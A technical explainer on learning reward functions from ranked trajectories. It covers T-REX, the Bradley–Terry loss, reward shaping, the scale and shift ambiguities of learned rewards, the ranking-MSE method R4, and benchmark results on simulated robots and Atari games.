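# Learning rewards from ranked trajectories: T-REX, self-supervised reward shaping and the need for exploration

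## Rewards, trajectories and the two problems that rankings address

Learning a reward from ranked trajectories is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. The technique starts from records of several attempts at a task, ranked from worst to best. A classifier learns to predict which of any two attempts ranks higher. It gives each situation in a record a number and compares the totals. Once it predicts well, these numbers can serve as the reward for training a program. Brown, Goo and colleagues published the best-known version, Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). Later work applied the same classifier to a learning program's own attempts.

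Rankings address two older problems. First, people who show a machine how to do a task often do it badly, and the usual ways of inferring a goal from their behaviour carry over their mistakes. Second, many tasks give a reward only on success, so the learner has to work out which of its many steps mattered.

### Basic terms

The learning program is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. At each step the agent observes the current *state* and picks an *action*; the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent picks actions according to a *policy*, which in general assigns a probability to each action in each state. Researchers usually model this interaction as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

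A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states, and often actions, from one run. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on give the return

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

When the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, the agent gives more weight to later rewards (Yuan, 2022, *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*). The *value* of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return from that state onwards. An *optimal* policy has the highest expected return.

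As an example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It starts in cell 0 and can step left or right (a step left from cell 0 leaves it where it is). Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other step gives 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the goal reaches it on the fourth step, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. An agent that steps right, steps back and then walks to the goal needs six steps, for a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.590.

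The reward in the corridor is *extrinsic*, meaning that the environment supplies it and it defines the task. It is also *sparse*, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere. A *dense* reward distinguishes most states from one another, for instance by being slightly higher in each cell nearer the goal.

### Inferring a goal from flawed demonstrations

People can perform many tasks for which nobody can write down a good reward function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of finding the reward function that best explains an expert's policy or a set of demonstrated trajectories. One well-known application recovered a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used them to train a helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres. Recovering a reward is appealing because it transfers better than a copy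 of the pilot's actions. A small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless without changing the goal behind it.

The word "best" in that definition usually depends on the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) still describes a single optimal demonstrator as the typical premise. Under this assumption, a reward function r is acceptable if the demonstrator's policy earns at least as much expected return under r as any other policy.

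Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor always turns back once before going on. A reward under which that run is optimal has to make the second visit to cell 0 worth the delay, or be so flat that the delay doesn't lower the return. An agent trained on such a reward gains nothing by dropping the detour. Brown and colleagues raised this objection to standard inverse reinforcement learning. Because it infers a reward that justifies the demonstrations, a poor demonstrator produces a poor agent. Maximum-entropy methods tolerate occasional slips because they treat the demonstrator as only approximately optimal, but they still tie the agent's performance to the demonstrator's. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the problem to maximum-likelihood estimation, which tends to give higher reward to whatever the demonstrators did often, whether or not it was good.

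A second weakness of the same acceptability test is that many reward functions pass it, including useless ones. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with noticing this first. If every reward is zero, every policy has a return of zero, so the demonstrator's policy ties for best and the all-zero reward counts as a perfect explanation of any behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore needs another principle for choosing among the rewards that fit.

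If a ranking places trajectory B above trajectory A, an acceptable reward must give B a strictly higher return than A. The all-zero reward gives both a return of zero, so, as Brown and colleagues point out, a single pair of unequally ranked demonstrations is enough to eliminate it. Rankings also mean that the demonstrations don't have to be good. For example, a judge might compare two flawed runs of the corridor, one with a single detour (six steps) and one with two detours (eight steps), and prefer the shorter. A reward of −1 per step, without discounting, gives returns of −6 and −8, which matches the judge's preference. The same reward gives a return of −4 to the direct walk, which neither demonstrator performed, so an agent that trains on it can do better than both demonstrators. The word "extrapolation" in T-REX refers to this possibility.

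Many rewards, some of them absurd, fit the single comparison in the corridor example equally well. The constant reward of −1 per step is one of them, and it agrees with the judge only because the two runs differ in length. Any constant reward ties runs of equal length, so a strict ranking of two such runs would rule it out. Narrowing the choice of rewards takes many comparisons over varied runs. Rankings also require strict preferences. Kim and colleagues note that rankings provide nothing to learn from when demonstrators are equally good but specialise in different tasks.

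### Sparse rewards and the assignment of credit

The other problem arises even when the goal is clear. A sparse reward, given only when the agent completes the task, is often the easiest and most faithful way to specify that task. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recommends this binary form as a specification but observes that agents often cannot learn from it in a practical amount of time. The agent has to reach the reward before it can learn anything from it, and then has to work out which of its actions led there.

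Minsky (1961) described the attribution problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. A game of chess ends in a win or a loss, and each result follows from a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky asked how a machine could divide the credit among them. Dividing it equally works only where the decisions are largely independent, and systems whose decisions are independent are weak at solving problems. He quoted Allen Newell, who doubted that "win, lose, or draw" held enough information for a machine to learn from in any reasonable time. Newell proposed breaking the problem into subgoals and reinforcing those, and Minsky agreed.

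*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines *credit assignment* as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience. It gives the example of a small environment in which the agent chooses between two actions in every state, but only the first choice determines whether it will reach the reward. A successful trajectory contains several actions and one reward, and doesn't show that only the first action mattered, so an agent that has seen one success might as easily credit the last. *SpikeCredit* (2026) makes the more general point that many step-by-step explanations are compatible with the same final outcome.

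A ranking is also a judgement on whole trajectories, so a judge who prefers one to another has not identified the moments that made it better. Brown and colleagues note that this is true even when the judge gives numerical scores. Fitting a reward function to the ranking forces a choice about which moments to credit, because the function has to give each state a number and the same function has to fit all the compared trajectories. States that appear mainly in the better trajectories tend to receive higher numbers. The result is a dense reward built from sparse judgements, though its quality depends on whether those states contributed to success or merely accompanied it.

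### Reward shaping and what it can guarantee

*Reward shaping* means changing the reward to make learning faster. Some authors use the term only when the designer adds an extra reward F to the extrinsic reward R, as Bahrpeyma (2026) does in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Here the term also covers replacing R entirely, because several ranking-based methods do that.

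Shaping can go wrong in ways a designer does not foresee. In a much-cited example from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for progress. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward over and over. The same fault occurs in the corridor if the designer adds 0.5 for every step to the right and deducts nothing for steps to the left. An agent that moves back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever then earns more than one that goes to the goal, as the middle column of returns below shows.

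| Run in the corridor (γ = 0.9) | Extrinsic reward only | With 0.5 added per step right | With a potential-based term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, 4 steps | 0.73 | 2.45 | 0.00 |
| One step back, 6 steps | 0.59 | 2.48 | −0.14 |
| Between cells 0 and 1 for ever | 0.00 | 2.63 | −0.73 |

The bonus for stepping right has turned the order of the three runs upside down. The last column uses a safer construction, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives every state a number, and adds to each move from a state s to a state s' the term

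F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The shaping reward is positive when the agent moves to a state of sufficiently high potential and negative when it moves back. Over a whole trajectory, the terms cancel in sequence. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which removes the γΦ(s₁). Only −Φ(s₀) and a term for the final state remain. The final term vanishes in an endless run if Φ is bounded. In a run that ends, the designer can remove it by setting Φ to zero at every terminal state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every run from the same start by the same amount, so the agent can't gain extra shaping reward overall by repeating a loop.

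The last column of the table uses the values of cells 0 to 3 under the optimal policy as their potentials (0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1) and gives the goal a potential of 0. Each return in that column is the extrinsic return minus 0.729, so the runs keep the same order. But the agent now gets useful information at every step, because each step to the right scores zero and each step to the left scores below zero.

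Potential-based shaping thus guarantees that the shaped reward has the same optimal policies as the original. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that shaping lowers the value of every policy from a given state by the same Φ(s), so it also preserves the ranking of suboptimal policies. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that potential-based shaping and rescaling the reward by a positive factor are the only kinds of transformation guaranteed to preserve optimal policies in every environment. Any other kind requires further assumptions about the environment.

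Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged, but Bahrpeyma stresses that the classical theorems do not show that it helps the agent learn. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the benefit partly to the agent's initial value estimates, which affect whether it can use the shaping term to guide its exploration. Designing a good potential also requires knowledge of the task. The potential in the table required the optimal values, and a designer who already had those would have little need for learning. A reward fitted to rankings requires less prior knowledge, but it need not be potential-based, so Devidze classes rewards that agents learn for themselves as lacking the guarantee.

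### Three meanings of "intrinsic reward"

The literature on these methods uses "intrinsic reward" in three senses. Brown and colleagues write of a demonstrator's "internal goal or intrinsic reward", meaning whatever the demonstrator was trying to achieve. In Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient (LIRPG), a method from 2018, an intrinsic reward is a reward function that the agent adjusts during training to do better on the extrinsic reward. In the exploration research that Yuan surveys, it is typically a bonus for novelty, such as one that shrinks as the agent visits a state more often.

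The differences matter because a reward for novelty, unlike the other two, has no necessary connection with the task. From here on, *learned reward* means any reward function with adjustable parameters that a program fits to data, and *intrinsic reward* means a learned reward that an agent fits for its own training. An *exploration bonus* is a reward for reaching rarely seen states, and the *demonstrator's goal* is the demonstrator's private aim.

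### Where a ranking comes from

T-REX takes its ranking from an outside judge, who may compare demonstrations in pairs or rate each one on a scale. The judge need not be able to perform the task well or say what makes a run good. Runs can also be ranked without a judge, by their returns under the environment's extrinsic reward. Self-supervised Online Reward Shaping (SORS), a method from 2021, ranks the agent's own trajectories this way while the agent trains. In the corridor, however, every run that misses the goal has a return of zero, so returns cannot rank failed runs, whereas a judge can rank them by how close they came.

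## How a ranking of trajectories becomes a reward function

T-REX fits its reward function by supervised learning, that is, from labelled examples. Brown and colleagues point out that this stage needs no access to the environment, because the program only classifies recorded data. T-REX also uses only the states in each run, not the demonstrator's actions, so a video of the run is enough.

### From a ranked pair to a predicted probability

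The learned reward is a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters. It takes one observation and returns one number. In the Atari video games that Brown and colleagues used as tests, an observation was a stack of four consecutive screen images. They masked the score and the number of remaining lives so that the network could not simply read them off the screen. Training repeats these steps:

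1. Pick two trajectories of different rank at random.
2. Cut a stretch of the same length, called a *segment*, from each.
3. Pass every observation in both segments through the network to get its reward.
4. Add up the rewards in each segment. The two sums are the segments' learned returns.
5. Convert the sums into a predicted probability that the segment from the higher-ranked trajectory is the better one.
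6. Adjust the network's parameters to raise that probability.

Step 5 uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write R⁺ for the learned return of the segment from the better trajectory and R⁻ for that of the segment from the worse one. The predicted probability of the correct ranking is

p = exp(R⁺) / (exp(R⁻) + exp(R⁺)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R⁺ − R⁻))).

The sums serve as *logits*, unbounded scores that an exponential formula converts into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the sums. Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this formula to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.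 In that work, people compared one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour, and a reward network was fitted to their answers. T-REX uses the same formula but takes its labels from a ranking of complete runs.

The cross-entropy loss for one pair is

L = −log p,

and the total loss adds this up over the ranked pairs. A pair costs 0.69 when the prediction is an even guess, 0.11 when the network gives the correct order a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when it gives the correct order only 0.1. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences (*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies it to ratings of written answers, but the formula is the same).

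The learned returns in these formulas are undiscounted sums, although Brown and colleagues' general loss also allows discounted returns. Christiano and colleagues interpret the undiscounted sum as assuming that the judge doesn't care when something happens within a clip. With discounting, a state near the start of a clip would get more credit than the same state near the end.

### How the loss assigns credit to single states

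Write d for the lead R⁺ − R⁻. The loss is then log(1 + exp(−d)), and its derivative with respect to d is −(1 − p). Suppose for simplicity that every state s has its own separate reward r(s), and that s occurs n⁺(s) times in the better segment and n⁻(s) times in the worse one. Raising r(s) by a small amount raises d by n⁺(s) − n⁻(s) times that amount, so

∂L/∂r(s) = −(1 − p) · (n⁺(s) − n⁻(s)).

To lower the loss, gradient descent raises the reward of states that occur more often in the better segment and lowers the reward of states that occur more often in the worse one. The factor 1 − p is the prediction error, which is large while the network ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident in the correct ranking.

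Suppose the worse trajectory is A, B, B, the better one is A, B, C, and all rewards start at zero. Both sums are zero, so the predicted probability is 0.5. A occurs once in each trajectory and cancels. B occurs twice in the worse trajectory and once in the better, so its derivative is +0.5, while C occurs only in the better trajectory and has a derivative of −0.5. With a step size of 1, the first update lowers B to −0.5 and raises C to 0.5. The next two updates change both rewards in the same directions by smaller amounts.

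| Updates | r(A) | r(B) | r(C) | Probability of the correct order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.14 |

Although the judge compared only whole runs, C gets the credit because the two runs differ only in their last state. The rewards for the states they share cancel when one run's total is subtracted from the other's.

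B's low reward means only that B did worse than C in this comparison, not that B is a bad state. Suppose the judge also ranks A, A, B above A, A, A. If we start again from zero and train on both pairs, the first update lowers A to −0.5, raises C to 0.5 and leaves B at zero because its two changes cancel. These two comparisons produce a graded reward, with A below B and B below C, so an agent that trains on it gets more reward for moving from A to B even before it reaches C.

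The same calculation can also reward parts of a run that are irrelevant to the task. If the better run had been A, C, D, with D irrelevant, C and D would have gained equally. Only further comparisons in which D appears in poor runs, or C appears without D, could separate them. Kim and colleagues prove, with an example of three actions, that this loss can produce a wrong reward even when the ranking is correct.

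A real network computes every state's reward with the same parameters, so the rewards aren't independent. The update follows the sum of the network's gradients over the better segment minus the sum over the worse one, again multiplied by 1 − p. Raising the reward of C also raises the reward of observations that the network represents similarly to C, including some that no demonstrator ever reached. T-REX relies on this to extrapolate beyond the demonstrations. Because the parameters are shared, A's reward can also drift, even though A cancels in the subtraction.

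### Segments and their noisy labels

Most of the T-REX experiments on Atari started from 12 demonstrations, which make only 66 pairs. To get enough examples to train a neural network, Brown and colleagues used pairs of shorter segments cut from the demonstrations. For most games they drew 6,000 pairs, with segments of 50 to 100 observations. For robots simulated in MuJoCo they drew 5,000 pairs, with segments of 50 observations. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) used the same loss and the same kind of random segments to train agents from fixed datasets of recorded behaviour. Performance generally fell only a little when just 5% of the trajectories were ranked, which meant ten trajectories in one dataset of a hopping robot.

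The price is noise in the labels. Nobody judges the segments, so each pair inherits its label from the two parent trajectories. A poor run may contain a good stretch and a good run a poor one, and the label is then wrong for that pair. The three-state example shows how this happens. Cutting A, B, B and A, B, C into segments of two states gives four possible pairs:

| From the worse run | From the better run | Effect of an update from zero | Worse segment starts later? |
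|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | None | No |
| A, B | B, C | C up, A down | No |
| B, B | A, B | A up, B down | Yes |
| B, B | B, C | C up, B down | No |

If the task is to get from A through B to C, the label in the third row is misleading, since B, B is further along than A, B. But over all four pairs, the two changes to A cancel, while B goes down twice and C goes up twice. The uncut trajectories moved the rewards the same way. Wrong labels do limited damage as long as their errors don't all push the rewards in the same direction.

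For Atari, Brown and colleagues added a rule that removes the third row. They first cut a segment from the worse trajectory at a random starting time, then cut one of equal length from the better trajectory that starts at the same time or later. They found this worked better than cutting both at random, and offered two likely reasons. The rule never compares a late part of a worse game with an early part of a better one, when the worse player may well have got further. It also favours rewards that increase as the game progresses. The table shows both effects. Without the third row, A and B each go down once and C goes up twice, so the early state A now also scores below the final state C.

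This rule adds the assumption that later parts of a game tend to be better, which is not in the ranking. Because the better segment now comes from later in the game on average, the model can learn to reward anything on the screen that changes steadily with time, even if it is unrelated to playing well. The assumption suits games in which progress is cumulative, but it would not suit a task in which the agent has to hold a steady state or return to where it began.

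Short segments can also leave out important parts of a trajectory. In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained with a reward learned from short segments scored no points. Brown and colleagues instead trained the reward on 2,000 pairs of nearly complete games, keeping only every third to sixth frame.

A more basic objection is that people do not always prefer the segment with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip contains no penalty and the second contains a small one, so the first has the higher sum, though most people would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose comparing segments by *regret* instead, the amount by which the decisions in a segment fall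 short of optimal ones. They collected 1,812 human comparisons from a simple delivery game. The regret model predicted held-out comparisons best, with an average cross-entropy of 0.573, compared with 0.620 for the summed-reward model and 0.693 for guessing.

The two models agree when both runs start in the same state and continue to the end, if actions have predictable results. The objection therefore applies less to T-REX's ranking of complete runs than to the segments it cuts from them. A segment inherits a label that reflects the whole parent run, but its learned return covers only the segment itself.

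### What the loss leaves undetermined

The loss depends only on the difference between two sums, so reward functions that produce the same differences have the same loss. If every reward increases by a constant c, the returns of two 50-observation segments both increase by 50c, so their difference, the probability and the loss stay the same. A dataset of equal-length segments therefore contains no information about c.

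This is harmless if every run lasts equally long, because the constant then adds the same amount to every return. But if the agent can affect how long a run lasts, the constant can change which behavior is best. In the corridor from the previous section, a reward of −1 per step makes the agent hurry to the goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes it +1 per step, and without discounting the agent then does best by never arriving. Knox and colleagues make the same point with a grid world and report that reward learning from summed returns performed "catastrophically poorly" in such tasks unless they corrected for it.

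Comparisons between runs of different lengths constrain the constant. If a judge prefers a corridor run of six steps to one of eight, adding c to every reward changes the preferred run's lead in total reward by 6c − 8c = −2c. Lowering c therefore reduces the loss, so training moves towards a negative reward per step. Knox and colleagues used this when collecting data, by pairing segments that reached the end of a run at different times and giving the steps after the end zero reward. Such pairs can show whether an additional step is good or bad, which pairs with equal numbers of steps cannot.

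The scale of the rewards is also undetermined when the labels are perfectly consistent. In the worked example, any positive gap d between C and B ranks the pair correctly, but the loss log(1 + exp(−d)) keeps falling as d grows. Whenever a reward function ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its rewards lowers the loss, so no finite reward function fits best. The gap grows slowly during training. With a step size of 1, it is about 5.3 after 100 updates and about 7.6 after 1,000.

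Contradictory labels stop this growth. If 80% of the labels favour C over B and 20% favour B over C, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability that C is preferred is 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of log 4, or about 1.39. The Bradley–Terry model thus uses how often judges disagree to estimate how much better one option is. A perfectly consistent ranking contains no disagreement from which to estimate this, and Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons without noise can fail even to determine the optimal policy. As a side effect, the wrong labels that T-REX's segments inherit limit the scale of the reward.

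Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can affect training. Sestini and colleagues applied simple linear changes, such as multiplying by a constant, to the true reward for a simulated running robot so that it resembled the reward they had learned from rankings. An agent trained on the altered reward performed better than one trained on the original, apparently because it could estimate future returns more accurately. Scale also matters when the learned reward is combined with another term. Brown and colleagues added a standard penalty for motor effort to the learned reward for the MuJoCo robots, and the penalty's influence depended on the scale of the learned reward.

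### Remedies for shift and scale

Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, noting that the learning problem leaves the position of the rewards "underdetermined". They also trained an *ensemble*, a set of networks fitted to different random samples of the data, normalised each network separately and averaged the results. Brown and colleagues did much the same for the MuJoCo robots, training five networks on different random pairs, dividing each one's output by its standard deviation and giving the agent the average. Without that division, the network with the largest scale would dominate the average.

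Dividing by the standard deviation sets the reward's scale but leaves its constant undetermined. Subtracting the mean sets the constant by convention rather than from evidence, so a per-step reward may still have the wrong sign. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be one reason researchers so often force every run to last the same number of steps.

For Atari, Brown and colleagues passed each learned reward through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. This limits the scale of the rewards but also makes them all positive, so the agent gains something from each additional step. That helps in tasks where the agent needs to survive, but is harmful when it should finish quickly. The sigmoid can also reverse a ranking that the network had learned correctly. For example, rewards of 4 and −1 add up to 3, more than the 2 from rewards of 1 and 1, but after the sigmoid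 the first pair adds up to about 1.25 and the second to about 1.46.

Other remedies limit the growth during training. The simplest is to stop early. Brown and colleagues trained for a fixed number of updates, 10,000 for MuJoCo and 30,000 for most Atari games. Knox and colleagues saw no overfitting with a simple linear reward function, but they recommend using the loss on held-out data to decide when to stop training a more complex one. Christiano and colleagues penalized large parameters and adjusted the strength of the penalty until the loss on held-out data was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

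They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability at 0.95, so one mistaken label adds at most about 3.0 to the loss, however far apart the two returns are. The assumption limits the effect of human error on the reward, but it does not bound the reward's scale, because the loss on a correctly ranked pair still falls as the gap between the returns widens.

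Researchers still use and refine these remedies. For preferences without noise, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) solves for reward weights that satisfy every comparison, then rescales them so that their absolute values add up to 1. For noisy preferences, it trains an ensemble of ten networks with a penalty on large parameters. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes the drift of predicted probabilities towards 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry models, and adds a loss term that slows the growth of the reward gap. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing items whose rewards are fairly close, since the logit diverges as a probability approaches 0 or 1.

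### Ratings instead of pairs: the ranking mean squared error

When a person rates trajectories on a scale, pairwise classification discards some of the information. Comparing a trajectory rated 3 with one rated 0 produces the same training label as comparing a trajectory rated 1 with one rated 0. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, January 2026) presents an alternative called Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4). In R4, a person watches one trajectory at a time and assigns it to one of n classes, numbered from 0 (worst) to n − 1 (best).

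At each training step, R4 draws one trajectory from every class, computes their discounted learned returns and ranks them from 0 to n − 1. The loss is the average squared difference between each trajectory's rank and its class:

L = (1/n) · Σ (rank of trajectory i − class of trajectory i)².

Suppose three trajectories belong to classes 1, 2 and 0, and their learned returns put them in ranks 0, 2 and 1. The first and third are each off by one, so the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Because the errors are squared, large ones increase the loss disproportionately. With four classes, swapping two neighbours gives a loss of 0.5, while swapping the best and the worst gives 4.5.

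Ordinary ranks stay constant as the returns change and then jump when two returns cross, so gradient descent cannot use them. R4 uses *soft ranks* instead, which vary smoothly. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and one setting of the method gives soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. When the returns are far enough apart, the soft ranks equal the ordinary ones. The loss can then reach exactly zero with finite returns, whereas the pairwise loss keeps falling as the gap between returns widens. Kharyal and colleagues still use an ensemble and a penalty on large rewards.

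They prove that the reward functions that minimise this loss are exactly those that give every trajectory in a higher class a higher return than every trajectory in a lower one. They call this set of solutions complete and minimal, meaning that it contains every reward function that fits the ratings and no others. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors, that the network can represent the person's true reward function and that the ranks are exact. A second theorem allows a small error in each soft rank, up to about 0.41 with four classes.

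The set still contains every reward function that fits the ratings, including wrong ones, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the true one. The guarantee does distinguish R4 from the earlier rating-based method RbRL, which pulls all the returns in a class towards the middle of a fixed interval and can therefore exclude the true reward. Kharyal and colleagues also analyse noisy ratings, for which the loss is lowest when a trajectory's rank equals its average rating, so individual errors cause lasting harm only if they reverse the order of the averages.

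In their cleanest experiment, they changed only the loss. They trained reward functions on fixed sets of simulated ratings for three robot tasks, once with R4 and once with RbRL, and then trained agents with those reward functions. R4 led to a significantly higher final return on the reaching arm and significantly faster learning on the double pendulum and the running robot.

A larger experiment collected simulated feedback while the agent was learning. It included three methods that learn from pairwise preferences (PEBBLE, SURF and QPA). The table shows average final returns under the environment's own reward.

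| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, stand | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, run | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walk | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, run | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, stand | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 significantly outperformed all four other methods on four of the six tasks. On the two quadruped tasks, its difference from RbRL was not significant. All methods received the same number of labels, but each preference label compares two trajectories, so a person would have had to watch twice as many trajectories for the preference-based methods.

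These results don't show that the ranking loss itself is better than pairwise classification. R4 also collected feedback more often early in training, selected trajectories differently and used a changing set of rating classes. Kharyal and colleagues removed the first two features on three tasks, and performance stayed about the same on two of those tasks. But the experiment that isolated the loss compared R4 only with RbRL, so no experiment compared the ranking loss with pairwise classification on the same labels.

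Higher returns did not always come with a more accurate reward. Kharyal and colleagues measured how closely the learned reward's ranking of the training trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. On the cheetah task, R4's agent performed best, but its learned reward scored 0.60, against 0.81 to 0.88 for the preference-based methods. R4 had the highest score on the other two tasks they measured, walking and humanoid standing.

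In another test of R4, eight people chose their own rating scales, with between 4 and 12 classes, and each gave 100 ratings per task. R4 produced better agents than RbRL on both tasks, with an average final return of −27.7 against −44.6 for the reaching arm and 1,410 against 724 for a hopping robot. The participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but they gave only ratings, so the study did not compare this with the effort of ranking pairs.

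## What T-REX achieved and where it failed

In 2019, Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on three simulated robots and eight Atari games. For each task, they ranked poor demonstrations by true return, fitted a reward to the ranking and trained a new agent on that reward. The agent received none of the environment's own reward except a penalty for motor effort in the robot tasks. If it outperformed the best demonstration, the learned reward must have contained some information beyond what the demonstrators had done.

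### Simulated robots

The robots were HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Hopper (a single leg) and Ant (four legs). Each had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. To get bad demonstrations, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and stopped training after 64,000 simulation steps. They saved a copy of the agent's policy (a *checkpoint*) after every fifth training update and recorded one 1,000-step run from each. T-REX received only the worst of these runs, in sets of different sizes.

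The new agent's reward was the average output of the five reward networks plus the motor penalty. An agent trained on the penalty alone did not learn to move forward, so the incentive to walk must have come from the learned reward.

The table gives the distance each robot covered. The imitation column shows the better result from two methods that copy demonstrators, BCO (behavioural cloning from observation) and GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning).

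| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX, runs ranked by time | Better imitation method | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 7.7 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 23.6 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 57.1 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
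| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 26.6 | 182.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight sets. With the nine worst Hopper runs, it came close to an agent trained on the true reward. With the nine worst HalfCheetah runs, it went almost four times as far as the best of them, but it still crawled like the demonstrators, though faster. It learned a near-optimal HalfCheetah gait only from the set of 24 runs, which included better ones. On Ant, T-REX failed outright with the larger set. With the smaller set, it beat the best demonstration but covered a distance of only 4.9, while a competent agent covers 182.

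### Atari games

For most games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 demonstrations from checkpoints 50 updates apart. In Enduro they had to start at update 3,100, because the agent scored nothing until after update 3,000 and earlier runs would all have tied. They masked the score, the number of lives and other indicators of progress, such as the car's position in Enduro and the oxygen meter in Seaquest. They then trained an agent on each learned reward for 50 million frames.

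The last two columns below come from a repeat of the experiment in which paid workers judged the demonstrations. Each T-REX score is the average over 30 games for the best of three random seeds, so it represents a good training run rather than a typical one.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of workers' labels | T-REX, workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 63.0% | 3,457.2 |
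| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 88.1% | 253.2 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | 79.6% | −13.0 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 80.4% | 655.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 84.7% | 1,005.3 |

With the true ranking, T-REX outscored the best demonstration in every game but Hero, and in four games it more than doubled that demonstration's score. BCO scored below the average demonstration in all eight games. GAIL beat that average only in Space Invaders, even though it received the demonstrators' actions and ten runs from the best checkpoint.

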